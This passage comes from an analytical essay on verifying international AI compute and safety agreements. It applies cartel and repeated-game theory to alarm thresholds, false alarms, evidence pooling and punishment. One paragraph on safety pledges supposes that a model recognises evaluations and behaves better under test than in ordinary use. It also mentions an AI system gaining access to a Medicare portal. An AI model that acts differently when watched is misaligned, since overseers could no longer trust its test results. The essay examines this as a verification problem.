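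The proposal also fits a treaty poorly because it relies on honest cloud companies that know their customers and report to a common body. A government that wanted to break its own pledge might control the company that keeps the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises verifiers to assume that a single actor may be coordinating many apparently separate customers. Totals for each customer would miss a violation split this way, while a total across all customers would constantly flag every large cloud provider.

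### Sites and chips that nobody has declared

Power meters and cloud records cover only facilities that inspectors know about. To find the others, a government would probably begin with satellites, which don't require permission from the country being observed. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. A data centre of this size often has large cooling towers that look out of place on a small building. One a tenth of the size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits into a shipping container.

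The 10-megawatt figure is based on only one classifier, by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above that size in its small sample and missed the four below it. This result does not establish how often the classifier would mistake an ordinary factory for a data centre, and it does not account for deliberate concealment. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that even a secret site with 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out with full confidence, although it would be hard to hide.

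Whether a detection limit of 10 megawatts is low enough depends on the pledge. A rough illustration can be based on each H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. At that rate, a site with 10,000 H100s, which is at the limit of detection, would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about three days. A site with 1,000, well below the limit, would need a month. The larger site would need almost eight years to reach a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellites could therefore help enforce a high ceiling but would miss many violations of a low one.

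Satellite images are better for watching a known site grow than for finding a new one or telling what it is doing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* looks at sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. In April 2025, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structure was complete. Images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aircraft showed 35. Both discrepancies involved large outdoor objects, whereas pictures of a roofed building cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

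Sales records can also be used to trace chips. The research group Epoch AI, on whose data *How to Catch a GPU* draws, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. It located the facilities for only 15 percent, although it looked only for large sites. A determined investigator could probably identify the owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, but *How to Catch a GPU* guesses that on the order of a million would still be unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites at the limit of satellite detection. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it.

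A shortfall of a million chips, though alarming, is a poor signal of a violation because it exists in every quarter, whether or not anyone is violating the pledge. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. A sudden growth in the shortfall would be more informative if the parties had first agreed on a careful inventory.

### Safety pledges

Kimpson could measure a detection rate because he knew when his GPU was training. To measure one for a safety pledge, a researcher would need some cases in which developers had certainly kept the pledge and others in which they had certainly broken it. If the pledge is to test a model "adequately" before release, people may not agree on which cases are which. Hardly anyone has measured p or q for safety pledges, and for some of them it isn't clear what the measurement would mean.

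Vague wording in a pledge creates false alarms even when the evidence is perfect. If two powers can see every test the other's developers run, but in one quarter out of ten a complying power's tests seem inadequate to its rival, then the false-alarm probability p is at least 0.1, and more inspectors would not reduce it. More precise wording, such as a fixed list of tests, would reduce p, but partly by changing what the powers have promised. A developer could complete the list and release a dangerous model, and both powers would agree that it had kept its word.

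Much of the evidence also comes from the developer being monitored, which usually chooses which evaluations to run, when to stop and what to publish. If a developer that skipped its safety work is as likely to produce a reassuring report as one that did the work, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1, however detailed it is. Independent tests help only to the extent that they are harder for a violator to pass than for a compliant developer.

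Even a test run honestly can mislead, because a model may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave better than it does in ordinary use. The developer may be as unaware of this as its rival. In the example, suppose that a test has p = 0.05 and normally detects an unsafe model with probability q = 0.5, but that an unsafe model passes as often as a safe one when it recognises the test. If models recognise half of the tests, q falls to 0.275 and the ceiling on the agreement's value drops from 0.944 to 0.889. At δ = 0.95, the agreement fails once models recognise about 89 percent of the tests. Until the recognition rate is known, q remains uncertain even after a good result, and repeating the test will not help if the model recognises it every time.

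Some evidence comes from real incidents rather than tests, and it can arrive late. In June 2026, an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurer, but the incident became public only in September. A breach in May during testing of Google's Gemini was also not confirmed until September. Neither incident proves that anyone broke a pledge, but the parties to an agreement with quarterly reviews would have had to judge the second quarter before either was public.

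At δ = 0.95, delaying a punishment by one quarter reduces its present value by only 5 percent, so a short delay barely weakens the threat against a single violation. But a violator who expects the delay can violate again before the first alarm. If the powers ignore further alarms during a suspension, as they do in the example, both violations may bring only one punishment.

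## Where to set the alarm threshold

Power meters, classifiers and satellite analysts produce readings, which become alarms only when they pass a threshold that the parties must choose. The calculations so far let p and q vary independently, but for any one monitor they move together, because raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and detected violations.

### A cartel with a trigger price

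Green and Porter's cartel model is the classic treatment of this choice. Several firms each decide how much to produce. They cannot see one another's output, but they all see the market price, which is the normal price for their total output multiplied by a random demand shock. The shock averages 1, is independent across periods, and cannot be observed by the firms. A low price may therefore mean either that a firm overproduced or that demand was weak.

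The firms agree on a trigger price and a number T. Each restricts its output until the price falls below the trigger. Then they all produce what they would if they competed only once (the Cournot output) for T − 1 periods, whatever the price does. After that they restrict output again, and the cycle repeats. In one of Green and Porter's illustrations, a trade association publishes prices weekly, a compliant cartel has a 2.5 percent chance each week of hitting the trigger, and a price war lasts ten weeks. This cartel would have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of its time in price wars.

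A compute pledge can copy almost every part of this arrangement. Hidden training replaces hidden output, a joint inspectorate's quarterly reading replaces the market price, and the alarm threshold replaces the trigger price, though the suspicious sign is now a high reading rather than a low price. After an alarm, both powers train without restriction for a fixed suspension, the equivalent of Cournot output, and then return to the limit. The formula used above for the value of an agreement with fixed suspensions is Green and Porter's, with the one-off payoff set to 0 and a suspension of T quarters instead of T − 1 periods.

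Green and Porter say that their model suits an industry only under four conditions, which a compute pledge meets to varying degrees. The first is that monitoring is imperfect, which is certainly true of a compute pledge. The second is that everything except each firm's own output is public, which is true of a joint inspectorate's findings but not of national intelligence. The third is that firms can vary only their output, so they cannot single out a suspected cheat for punishment. Two governments have other ways to punish a cheat, such as banning chip exports. The fourth is that conditions stay the same from one period to the next. A compute pledge fits this condition worst, because the computation needed for a dangerous model changes from year to year, and a threshold that was right at signing could soon be wrong.

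In the Stanford lecture notes *Repeated Games II*, Levin (2006) describes the cartel's trade-off. A lower trigger price makes punishment less likely but increases the incentive to cheat. A longer punishment reduces that incentive but wastes more of the cartel's profit. The firms therefore have to choose the trigger price and the length of punishment together.

### Thresholds in the shared example

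Suppose that the inspectorate publishes one number per quarter. When both powers comply, the number follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When one power violates, the mean rises to 2 and the spread stays the same. For a threshold c,

p = 1 − Φ(c) and q = 1 − Φ(c − 2),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal reading with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The discount factor is still 0.95 and the temptation 0.5. The fourth column below gives the smallest harm that deters, H = g/(q − p), in quarters' worth of compliance. The last column gives the ceiling 1 − g/(L − 1).

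| Threshold | p | q | Harm needed | Shortest suspension that deters | Highest value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 0.85 | 1 quarter | 0.958 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 1.05 | 2 quarters | 0.976 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 1.65 | 2 quarters | 0.990 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 16% | 3.2 | 4 quarters | 0.996 |
| 3.5 | 0.023% | 6.7% | 7.5 | 10 quarters | 0.998 |
| 3.9 | 0.005% | 2.9% | 17.4 | 49 quarters | 0.999 |
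| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 22.0 | none at δ = 0.95 | – |

In the table, the value rises with the threshold right up to the point where the agreement becomes impossible. As the threshold rises, q falls, but p falls much faster, so L grows from about 13 at the first threshold to 118 at 3 and 597 at 3.9. The punishment must also grow, because a violator who is caught less often must lose more each time. At a threshold of 4, deterrence requires a loss worth 22 quarters of compliance, but even the largest punishment, permanently ending the agreement, takes away only δ/(1 − δ), or 19 quarters' worth.

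The upper limit on the threshold is about 3.94. Just below it, compliant powers would wait more than 5,000 years on average for a false alarm, and about 97 percent of violations in any quarter would go unnoticed. At a threshold of 3.9, a power that violated every quarter for five years would have a better than even chance of never setting off the alarm. It would still be better off complying, because the rare alarm would bring a suspension of more than twelve years. This again assumes that one unnoticed violation cannot decide the contest.

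### Why the mathematics favours rare alarms

Green and Porter considered only a fixed punishment for any price below the trigger, though they mention that firms could make the length of the price war depend on how far the price had fallen. In a treaty, this would mean a short suspension for a slightly suspicious reading and a long one for a very suspicious reading. Such a rule is wasteful in the example, although it seems fairer and many people would expect a treaty to work that way.

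For normal signals, a reading of exactly x is e²ˣ⁻² times as likely after a violation as after compliance. The ratio is about 7 at a reading of 2, about 55 at 3 and about 400 at 4. Punishment harms innocent powers in proportion to how often compliance produces the reading that triggers it, and deters violators in proportion to how often a violation does. For the same expected harm to innocent powers, punishing readings near 4 therefore deters violations far more than punishing readings near 2. Suppose the powers imposed a harm of 0.8 quarters for readings between 2 and 3 and about twice as much above 3. This would be just enough to deter a violation, and the agreement would be worth 0.981. If they instead ignored readings below 3 and imposed a harm of 3.2 quarters above it, the agreement would be worth 0.996.

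The same argument explains a general result about cartels. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, allowed the firms in Green and Porter's model to use much more complicated rules and found that an optimal symmetric rule needs only two output levels and two sets of prices. According to a survey by Pearce, quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)*, the firms respond to each price by either restarting the best equilibrium or starting the worst one. A larger alarm region with a milder punishment would distinguish good behaviour from bad less well.

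*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) proved a stronger version, that under certain conditions an efficient equilibrium must use extreme continuations after every history, so the all-or-nothing form is required.

In the example, the best continuation is a fresh start and the worst is a permanent race. Tolerant grim trigger already used only these two, but with a yes-or-no alarm the powers had to draw lots to decide which alarms to ignore. Wolitzky points out that a continuous reading makes the lottery unnecessary, because small differences in the reading can decide this instead. The powers also benefit because they can now ignore the least incriminating readings rather than a random selection.

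This also explains why permanent punishment can be optimal in Porter's analysis, even though it is very wasteful when p is fixed at 0.05. If the powers can choose the threshold, they can raise it to about 3.94, where permanent punishment is just enough to deter cheating. The agreement is then worth more than 0.999.

Levin shows that an agreement can never be worth exactly 1 when every reading can occur whatever the powers do, because deterrence requires that some readings lead to punishment. Lecture slides from MIT (2024) give an upper bound on the gain from violating that an agreement can deter, and this bound holds for every Nash equilibrium, not only for threshold rules. It depends on how detectable the violation is and on how much payoffs vary while everyone complies, so it is zero if nothing bad ever happens to compliant powers.

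### Small violations and loose limits

The table assumes that a power either complies or commits one particular violation. Green and Porter's firms can overproduce by any amount, and in equilibrium the profit from one more unit of output equals the added risk of a price war multiplied by what the war would cost. A compute limit raises the same difficulty, because a power could exceed it by a small amount.

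Suppose the gain from a violation is proportional to the shift in the reading. A violation one-fourth the standard size then moves the mean by 0.5 and gains 0.125. At a threshold of 3, it raises the chance of an alarm only from 0.13 to 0.62 percent, so deterring it would take a harm of about 26 quarters. That is more than a permanent breakdown can inflict, although a four-quarter suspension is enough to deter the full violation. At a threshold of 2, the smaller violation raises the chance of an alarm from 2.3 to 6.7 percent, and a harm of 2.8 quarters is enough to deter it.

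To deter violations of every size up to the standard one, the harm must be at least 0.25/φ(c), where φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at the threshold c. The agreement is then worth at most 0.895 at a threshold of 2 and 0.911 at 2.5, and it fails at thresholds above about 2.6. High thresholds therefore encourage repeated small breaches. This matters less if a power gains almost nothing from a small overrun, which may be true where only a very large training run would produce a dangerous model.

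The parties could also promise less. In *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (1981; journal version 1983), Porter found that a cartel that can choose its trigger price, the length of its price wars and its output together should generally produce more than the output that would maximize joint profit in a single period. Green and Porter explain that members give up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer and shorter. The best output never falls as demand gets noisier or as the number of firms grows, and with very many firms it approaches the level they would choose without a cartel.

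For a compute pledge, this suggests a looser limit when monitoring is poor. Suppose that raising the permitted size of training runs reduces the value of mutual compliance from 1 to 0.97 and the temptation from 0.5 to 0.4. The looser limit then lowers the ceiling from 0.944 to 0.926 when L = 10, but raises it from 0.667 to 0.703 when L = 2.5. The example leaves out any effect of the looser limit on detection. Forbidden runs could become easier to detect because they would be larger, or harder to pick out because there would be more permitted activity around them.

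### Why the threshold cannot make up for a weak signal

Extreme thresholds have an advantage only when a violation moves the reading a long way. The next table gives the highest threshold that still deters a violation. The table covers the earlier case of a single possible violation, with δ still at 0.95 and g at 0.5.

| Shift caused by a violation | Highest workable threshold | Value of the agreement |
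|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 3.9 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.965 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | none | – |

If a violation shifts the reading by a quarter of a standard deviation, no threshold works unless δ is at least 0.987. Wolitzky shows why δ must be so high. With normal noise, the best rule for two parties who always act alike is a tail test, which punishes readings beyond some point and ignores all others. When a violation moves the reading only slightly, only extreme readings are informative enough, so the parties have to set that point far out. But the chance that a violation triggers an alarm that would not have occurred otherwise then shrinks exponentially, while the punishment cannot exceed the agreement's entire future value. To sustain cooperation as the noise grows, δ has to approach 1 almost exponentially faster than the variance of the noise increases.

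A threshold near the limit also leaves little room to misjudge the other power's temptation to violate. At a threshold of 3.9, permanent punishment can deter a temptation of at most 0.54, so a rival whose temptation is 0.55 instead of 0.5 will violate. At 2.5, permanent punishment could deter a temptation of 5.1, so the powers could misjudge each other by a factor of ten and still repair the agreement with longer suspensions. Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 3.9 gains them less than 0.01 in value and removes almost all of this margin.

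### An innocent fault in one quarter out of a hundred

The table of thresholds seems to support rare alarms and severe punishment, but that result depends on the far end of the bell curve, where a compliant power produces a reading above 3.9 about once in 5,000 years. Real monitoring will probably produce false high readings more often, because sensors fail, clerks enter figures in the wrong unit, and harmless workloads can look like training, as the power-management oscillation on an A100 did.

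Suppose that in 1 percent of quarters such a fault produces a reading far above any threshold we might choose, whether or not anyone is violating the pledge. In the other 99 percent, the readings follow the same bell curves as before. The false-alarm rate is then 0.01 + 0.99p, and the detection rate is 0.01 + 0.99q.

| Threshold | p with faults | q with faults | Value without faults | Value with faults |
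|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 6.0% | 64% | 0.958 | 0.949 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 51% | 0.976 | 0.966 |
| 2.5 | 1.6% | 32% | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 17% | 0.996 | 0.964 |
| 3.5 | 1.0% | 7.6% | 0.998 | 0.922 |
| 3.9 | 1.0% | 3.8% | 0.999 | none |

The best threshold is now about 2.5. Raising it to 3.5 cuts detection by three quarters but reduces false alarms by only about a third, because the false-alarm rate cannot fall below 1 percent. At 3.9, where the agreement had seemed nearly perfect, it fails altogether.

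Two powers unaware of the faults could fail to deter violations even at a threshold well below 3.9. If they chose a threshold of 3.5 and the ten-quarter suspension that goes with it, they would expect a false alarm about once in a thousand years but get one about every 24 years of compliance. Because false alarms would interrupt the agreement more often, each power would have less to lose from a suspension. A violator's expected loss would be about 0.47, less than the gain of 0.5, so the suspension would no longer deter violations.

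Under the bell curves alone, a reading of 8 would be overwhelming evidence of guilt, since it would be more than a million times as likely after a violation as after compliance. Once faults are possible, a reading that extreme almost certainly comes from a fault and is practically no evidence of whether anyone violated. The powers would then impose the most severe punishment in response to the readings they understand least.

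The best threshold depends on the fault rate. It is about 3.1 if faults occur in one quarter out of a thousand, 2.5 at one in a hundred and 2 at one in twenty. Two powers would struggle to learn which rate they face. Ruling out a fault rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 compliant quarters without a fault, or 75 years of reports from the inspectorate. Records from many separate facilities would accumulate faster, but they would not reveal faults in the step that combines them into one reading.

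In this example, a power that doesn't know the fault rate has good reason to prefer a moderate threshold. For fault rates from zero to 5 percent, a threshold of 2.5 gives a value within about 0.02 of the best available if the powers adjust the punishment to match. A threshold of 3.5 does slightly better with no faults, but at a fault rate of 5 percent it gives only about 0.60, compared with 0.90 for 2.5. The figure of 2.5 depends on the assumed shift of two standard deviations, but a real monitor's threshold should likewise lie in a range where compliant operation has already produced enough readings to measure how often they occur.

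Capitaine and colleagues use definitions of equilibrium that let players disregard histories of vanishingly small probability, including those that follow extreme readings, which makes statistical tests much easier to analyze. But with a threshold near 3.9, an alarm is itself one of those improbable events, and the powers' response to it provides all of the deterrence.

The powers might try to exclude the faults. If every fault gave a reading above 6, they could treat readings between 3.5 and 6 as alarms and ignore anything higher. The standard violation would exceed 6 only about three times in 100,000, so they would lose almost no detection, and the value would return to about 0.998. The result of Abreu and colleagues allows such a rule, because it divides prices into two sets and does not require a single cut-off between them. However, a violator can choose how much to violate. A breach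 four times as visible as the standard one would shift the mean reading to 8, and about 98 percent of readings would then fall in the range the powers had agreed to ignore.

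## Gathering evidence over time before punishing

An inspectorate with a weak signal can add up several months of readings and set a threshold for the total, instead of judging each reading by itself. Suppose it takes one reading a month and a violation raises the average reading by one standard deviation. Over n months, a continuing violation raises the total by n standard deviations on average, but the random spread of the total grows only by a factor of √n, because high and low months partly cancel out. If the threshold gives 1 percent false alarms per test, the chance of catching the violation is 1 − Φ(2.33 − √n).

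| Months in the total | False alarms per test | Violations caught | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 9 |
| 3 | 1% | 28% | 28 |
| 6 | 1% | 55% | 55 |
| 9 | 1% | 75% | 75 |
| 12 | 1% | 87% | 87 |

Nine separate monthly tests would do much worse than one test of the nine-month total. If each monthly test had a 1 percent false alarm rate, the nine together would catch 58 percent of violations, but the chance of at least one false alarm would be almost 9 percent. If the inspectorate required stronger evidence for an alarm, so that this chance fell to 1 percent, the tests would catch only 16 percent of violations.

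The violator keeps its gains while the inspectorate waits. At the example's discount factor of 0.95 per quarter, or about 0.983 per month, the harm needed to deter it is still about six months' worth of compliance, whether the test is monthly or nine-month. This is because a power that violates for nine months gains about nine times as much as in one month, but the longer test also raises its added risk of an alarm about ninefold. Innocent powers suffer that harm once in 100 nine-month reviews instead of once in 100 months, so the highest value of the agreement rises from 0.939 to 0.993.

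### Cheating between reviews

That calculation assumes that a power violates in all nine months or in none. If an alarm does harm equal to the value of six months of compliance, the power does better by violating in four of the nine. It gains the value of two months of compliance, while the chance of an alarm rises only from 1 to 16 percent, an expected loss of about 0.9 months. To deter even a single month's violation, the harm has to be about 38 months.

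Publishing the readings every month makes the problem worse. After eight months of average readings, the alarm will sound only if the ninth is about seven standard deviations above normal. A violation that month would produce such a reading about one time in a billion. Even with a harm of 38 months, in about 91 percent of cases a power that had complied for eight months would gain by violating in the ninth.

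Economists use the term "review strategy" for a rule for judging a whole block of periods at once. They associate the idea with Roy Radner, who studied the monitoring of repeated dealings between a principal and an agent. Starting a fresh record after each review limits abuse, because a power cannot use years of good readings to offset one long violation. Longer reviews also let a power violate in a smaller share of the months. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, a power could violate in seven months out of nine and still have an even chance of passing. For the same chance, it could violate in 14 months of a 36-month review, or 23 months of a 100-month review. But 100 months is more than eight years, which may be far longer than the response window, the time in which a response could still help.

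### Holding back the results

The inspectorate could instead keep its findings secret until the review ends, so that neither power knows whether it has room to cheat. The weaker alarm from the earlier comparison sounds in 20 percent of quarters without a violation and 50 percent of quarters with one. With that alarm, the agreement is worth at most 0.667 if the powers act on each quarter's result. If the inspectorate releases two quarters' results together and the powers punish only when the alarm sounded in both, the agreement is worth about 0.83.

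This works because one punishment deters violations in two quarters. A power that violates in either quarter raises the chance of a double alarm from 4 to 10 percent, and the powers can set the harm from punishment high enough to deter that. Innocent powers suffer the expected harm once every two quarters instead of once a quarter. The scheme would fail if the inspectorate published the first quarter's result on time, because four times out of five it would report no alarm, and both powers could then violate in the second quarter without risking punishment.

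The need for a larger harm limits how many quarters' results the powers can hold back. Holding back three would require a harm of more than 40 quarters, which is impossible at δ = 0.95. With the standard alarm (p = 0.05, q = 0.5), even two quarters is slightly too long, because two false alarms in a row are so rare that the powers would need a discount factor of about 0.96. Secrecy may also be hard to keep, because a power that owns the monitored data centres can often estimate the inspectorate's readings from its own meters.

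In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce and colleagues compare three changes: a lower interest rate, which makes the parties more patient, a shorter period over which the parties hold their actions fixed, and a shorter lag before accumulated information reaches them. They show that the three changes are equivalent under perfect monitoring. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always increases the possibilities for cooperation, but the other two changes always reduce them when the interest rate is already small.

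The damage from shorter periods depends on the kind of news that arrives. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) explains the difference in the model of Pearce and colleagues, where signals of a single type arrive at random moments. The parties punish when bad news arrives, because it arrives more often after a violation. With good news, which arrives more often under compliance, they have to punish when none comes.

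For a compute pledge, the bad news might be a whistleblower's report and the good news a certificate from a surprise inspection. In this example, both have p = 0.05 and q = 0.5 per quarter. The table gives the likelihood ratio and the ceiling on the agreement's value if the powers judge each period separately.

| Period | Bad news: L | Bad news: ceiling | Good news: L | Good news: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
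| Quarter | 10 | 0.944 | 10 | 0.944 |
| Month | 12.2 | 0.955 | 2.2 | 0.567 |
| Week | 13.2 | 0.959 | 1.2 | none |

A whole quarter without a certificate is suspicious, but compliant powers go most weeks without one. If periods are shorter than about 16 days, good news cannot sustain the agreement, however patient the powers are. Bad news looks better with shorter periods only because the table is based on punishing after any report. With quarterly periods, the powers could instead punish only after two reports in the same quarter, which would raise L to about 120 and the ceiling to 0.996. A weekly version of this rule would not deter anyone at δ = 0.95 because two reports in the same week are too rare.

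An inspectorate risks less by acting quickly on a leaked document or a seized shipment of chips than on a missing certificate.

### When quick reactions destroy cooperation

Most monitoring data, such as meter readings and chip counts, drift up and down rather than arriving as sudden good or bad news, and a violation changes their average. Sannikov and Skrzypacz study this case with two firms that watch a noisy market price and can change their output every Δ units of time. They prove that as Δ approaches zero, the firms cannot earn more than they would without colluding.

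Suppose the monthly reading is the sum of daily readings. A violation still raises the monthly reading by one standard deviation, but it raises a daily reading by only 0.18 standard deviations. The next table shows the best two powers could do with different intervals between decisions, where at each decision they can change course and must choose whether to punish. They use the best threshold for each interval, punishment is permanent, and violating still gains half of what compliance is worth over the same interval.

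| Interval | Highest value of the agreement | Average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | none | – |
| Quarter | 0.998 | about 2,000 years |
| Month | 0.978 | about 210 years |
| Week | 0.87 | about 33 years |
| Day | 0.40 | about 3 years |
| Half a day | none | – |

The agreement fails at an interval of six years because the punishment comes too late, and at short intervals because there are too many false alarms. A one-day violation gains very little, so a small increase in the risk of an alarm would deter it, but daily readings are so noisy that even this small increase brings many false alarms. As the interval Δ shrinks, the gain from one violation falls in proportion to Δ. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that the chance of a false alarm in each interval falls only about as fast as √Δ, so false alarms become more frequent over any given month or year.

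In their numerical example, firms face an interest rate of 10 percent a year. If they can change output 100 times a year, they can earn at most 1.5 percent more than competing firms, whereas perfect collusion would earn them 12.5 percent more. For any fixed interval between output changes, more patience helps, and sufficiently patient firms can come close to perfect collusion.

An agreement to test only once a quarter fails when powers can react daily and everyone sees the data as they arrive. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why, using the case of colluding firms. After a good start to the review period, a firm can overproduce with little risk. After a bad start, it can cut back and avoid a price war, which gives it more reason to overproduce at the beginning. It also expects its rival to cut back after a bad start and so share the lost profit. They identify this expectation of shared losses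 as the main reason collusion collapses, because a single decision-maker would only benefit from the freedom to adjust.

The result rests on three assumptions, which compute pledges meet only in part. First, information has to arrive continuously rather than through sudden events. This is true of an aggregate power reading but not of a defector with documents. Second, the parties have to be able to change their conduct quickly. A government can move chips from permitted to forbidden work within a day, but it cannot build a secret data centre or finish a large training run that fast. Third, the signal has to depend only on the parties' combined conduct. Separate inspections in each country avoid the result because they give evidence about each party, but little cooperation is possible if the evidence about the two countries is highly correlated.

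Sannikov and Skrzypacz illustrate how to escape these conditions with a cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid. Its members first set a target price and watched the market. Prices fell, and the members could not tell who was responsible, although one of them, ADM, was overproducing. They then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month, and agreed that any company that sold too much would have to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. Members now received information monthly instead of continuously, and could see who had broken the agreement. One cartel's history cannot confirm the theorem, but a treaty body could make the same two changes.

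*Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012) tested the prediction in a laboratory. Pairs of students repeatedly chose to produce three or four units and saw only a noisy price. Depending on the session, they could change their output every period, every second period or every third. The experimenters chose the payoffs so that collusion was an equilibrium only when output could change every second period. Each of the 96 subjects played seven repeated games, with a new partner for each game.

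Over the whole experiment, subjects cooperated 25 percent of the time with one-period and two-period intervals and 21 percent with three-period intervals, and the differences were not statistically significant. At first they cooperated most when they could react fastest, but this cooperation declined with experience. In the last two games they cooperated most with the two-period interval, as the theory predicts, though the difference between one and two periods, which matters most for the theory, was still not significant. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that people need time to learn that quick reactions do harm, but governments may get few chances to learn this.

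### A limit on false alarms for the whole agreement

Ordinary statistical tests have a fixed sample size. If an inspectorate repeats a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate on new data every month, it has a 91 percent chance of at least one false alarm within 20 years. An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm below a chosen limit, no matter how long it runs or how often anyone checks it. The day-long power-meter test described earlier gives this kind of guarantee for a single facility.

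Capitaine and colleagues base a trigger strategy on such a test. In their model, players see one another's actions perfectly, but each has promised to choose its actions by a lottery that the others cannot see. For example, two powers might each promise to toss a private coin every month to decide which of two sites to open to inspectors. If one opens the same site three months in a row, the other cannot tell whether it has stopped tossing the coin.

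The test relies on an e-process, a running score of the evidence against compliance. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets every month, at fair odds, that the power is not complying. If the power does comply, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance that his money ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. The players can therefore limit the lifetime chance of a false alarm by choosing the score at which they punish.

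The players update the score by estimating, from a power's past actions, how likely its latest action was. They divide this estimate by the probability the power promised and multiply the score by the result. With two powers and a combined limit of 1 percent, punishment starts when either power's score reaches 200. A power that always opened the same site would reach this score in the twelfth month.

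An inspectorate could score the noisy monthly readings in much the same way, although this goes beyond the theorems of Capitaine and colleagues. If it knew that a violation shifts the reading by one standard deviation, it would multiply the score by e^(x − 1/2) after each reading x and sound the alarm when the score reached 100. It would catch a continuing violation after about 11 months on average, and roughly half of such violations within nine months. The nine-month review catches 75 percent, but it has a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 20 years, while the score keeps that chance below 1 percent no matter how long monitoring continues.

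This guarantee holds only if the inspectorate knows the distribution of readings under compliance. A clerical error that produced a reading of 8 would multiply the score by about 1,800 and end the agreement at once. The inspectorate can guard against such errors by capping the monthly multiplier at 5. The 1 percent limit would then hold even if a fault occurred at random in one month out of a hundred, and detection would take only a month or two longer.

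### Why a long clean record weakens the test

Capitaine and colleagues prove that their anytime-valid strategy is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than a small amount by departing from it. But the proof covers only stationary deviations, in which a player adopts one lottery at the start and keeps to it, so it does not apply to a power that complies for years and then begins to cheat.

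This gap is serious because the monthly score tends to shrink while a power complies. After five years the score would typically be about one ten-trillionth, and a power that then began to violate would take almost six more years on average to trigger the alarm. The inspectorate could restore quick detection by keeping the score from falling below 1, but a false alarm would then be certain eventually, and the lifetime limit would no longer hold.

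The second strategy of Capitaine and colleagues avoids this by dividing time into batches. After each batch, the players compare how often each player took each action with how often it promised to, and punish permanently if the two differ too much. They then discard the record. This rule deters deviations of every kind, because a player whose frequencies are close to the promised ones cannot have gained much. At most, it can take its most profitable actions early in the batch. Unlike the anytime-valid strategy, this strategy also remains an approximate equilibrium after almost any history of play.

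In return, the players give up the lifetime limit on false punishment. Each new batch could raise another false alarm, and Capitaine and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a false alarm will eventually end cooperation, although this can take so long that the players lose little.

For two players with two actions each and a tolerance of 10 percent, the formula in their proof requires about 1.1 million observations per batch, or 93,000 years of monthly readings. The anytime-valid strategy is also slow in theory, since one part of its bound on detection time is already about 2,300 observations at the same tolerance. These are worst-case guarantees, and a practical test could need far less data. Still, they suggest that the theorems are better suited to automated meters that take readings every second than to a body that reports once a month.

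The batch strategy's guarantee also depends on seeing every action, which ensures that a player who passes the test came close to keeping its promise. With a noisy meter, a power can violate throughout the batch and still pass by luck, as a quarter of violators do in the nine-month review.

An inspectorate that adopted the anytime-valid rule could publish its score every month. Before the two governments signed, it could also tell them the maximum chance that a false alarm would ever end the agreement, which might help them win approval at home. But each government could also use the published score to see how much its clean record would let it cheat without triggering punishment. Under the batch rule, the inspectorate would have to tell both governments that a false alarm will happen eventually, which makes permanent punishment hard to defend. It would also have to withhold the monthly readings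 until the end of each batch.

Withholding every reading until the review would be reckless if a single reading might reveal a breakout. The inspectorate could announce an exceptionally high reading immediately and keep the others secret until the review. A potential violator could then infer from its silence only that no reading had been exceptionally high, not whether the total was close to the threshold.

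## How long, how harsh and against whom to punish

Whichever test the inspectorate uses, the powers also have to agree on what follows an alarm. In the example, a suspension of two quarters was enough. For the general case, let the suspension last T quarters and let V again be the average value of the agreement. An alarm then costs each power

H = δ(1 − δᵀ)V/(1 − δ)

quarters' worth of compliance, and deterrence requires (q − p)H ≥ g. A longer suspension also lowers V, because false alarms trigger it too. Substituting the earlier formula for V allows for this and gives

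1 − δᵀ ≥ g(1 − δ)/(δ(q − (1 + g)p)).

The left-hand side is the share of the discounted future that the suspension takes up. In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.06. A suspension of 1.25 quarters would match it, so the shortest sufficient suspension in whole quarters is two. If the right-hand side exceeds 1, even a permanent suspension is too weak. The next table gives the shortest sufficient suspension, in quarters, for p = 0.05 and g = 0.5.

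| q − p | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
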